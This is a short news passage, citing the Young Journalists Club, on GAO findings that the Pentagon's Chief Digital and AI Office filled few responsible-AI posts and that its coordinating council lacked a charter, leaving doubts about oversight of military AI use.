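The Young Journalists Club also reports findings published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. By February 2026, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI. The council that coordinates this work had no charter setting out its responsibilities or how often it should meet. The outlet acknowledges that the vacancies do not prove that anyone used a particular targeting system without oversight. But they make it less likely that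 somebody was checking whether training and safeguards had changed what officers did.
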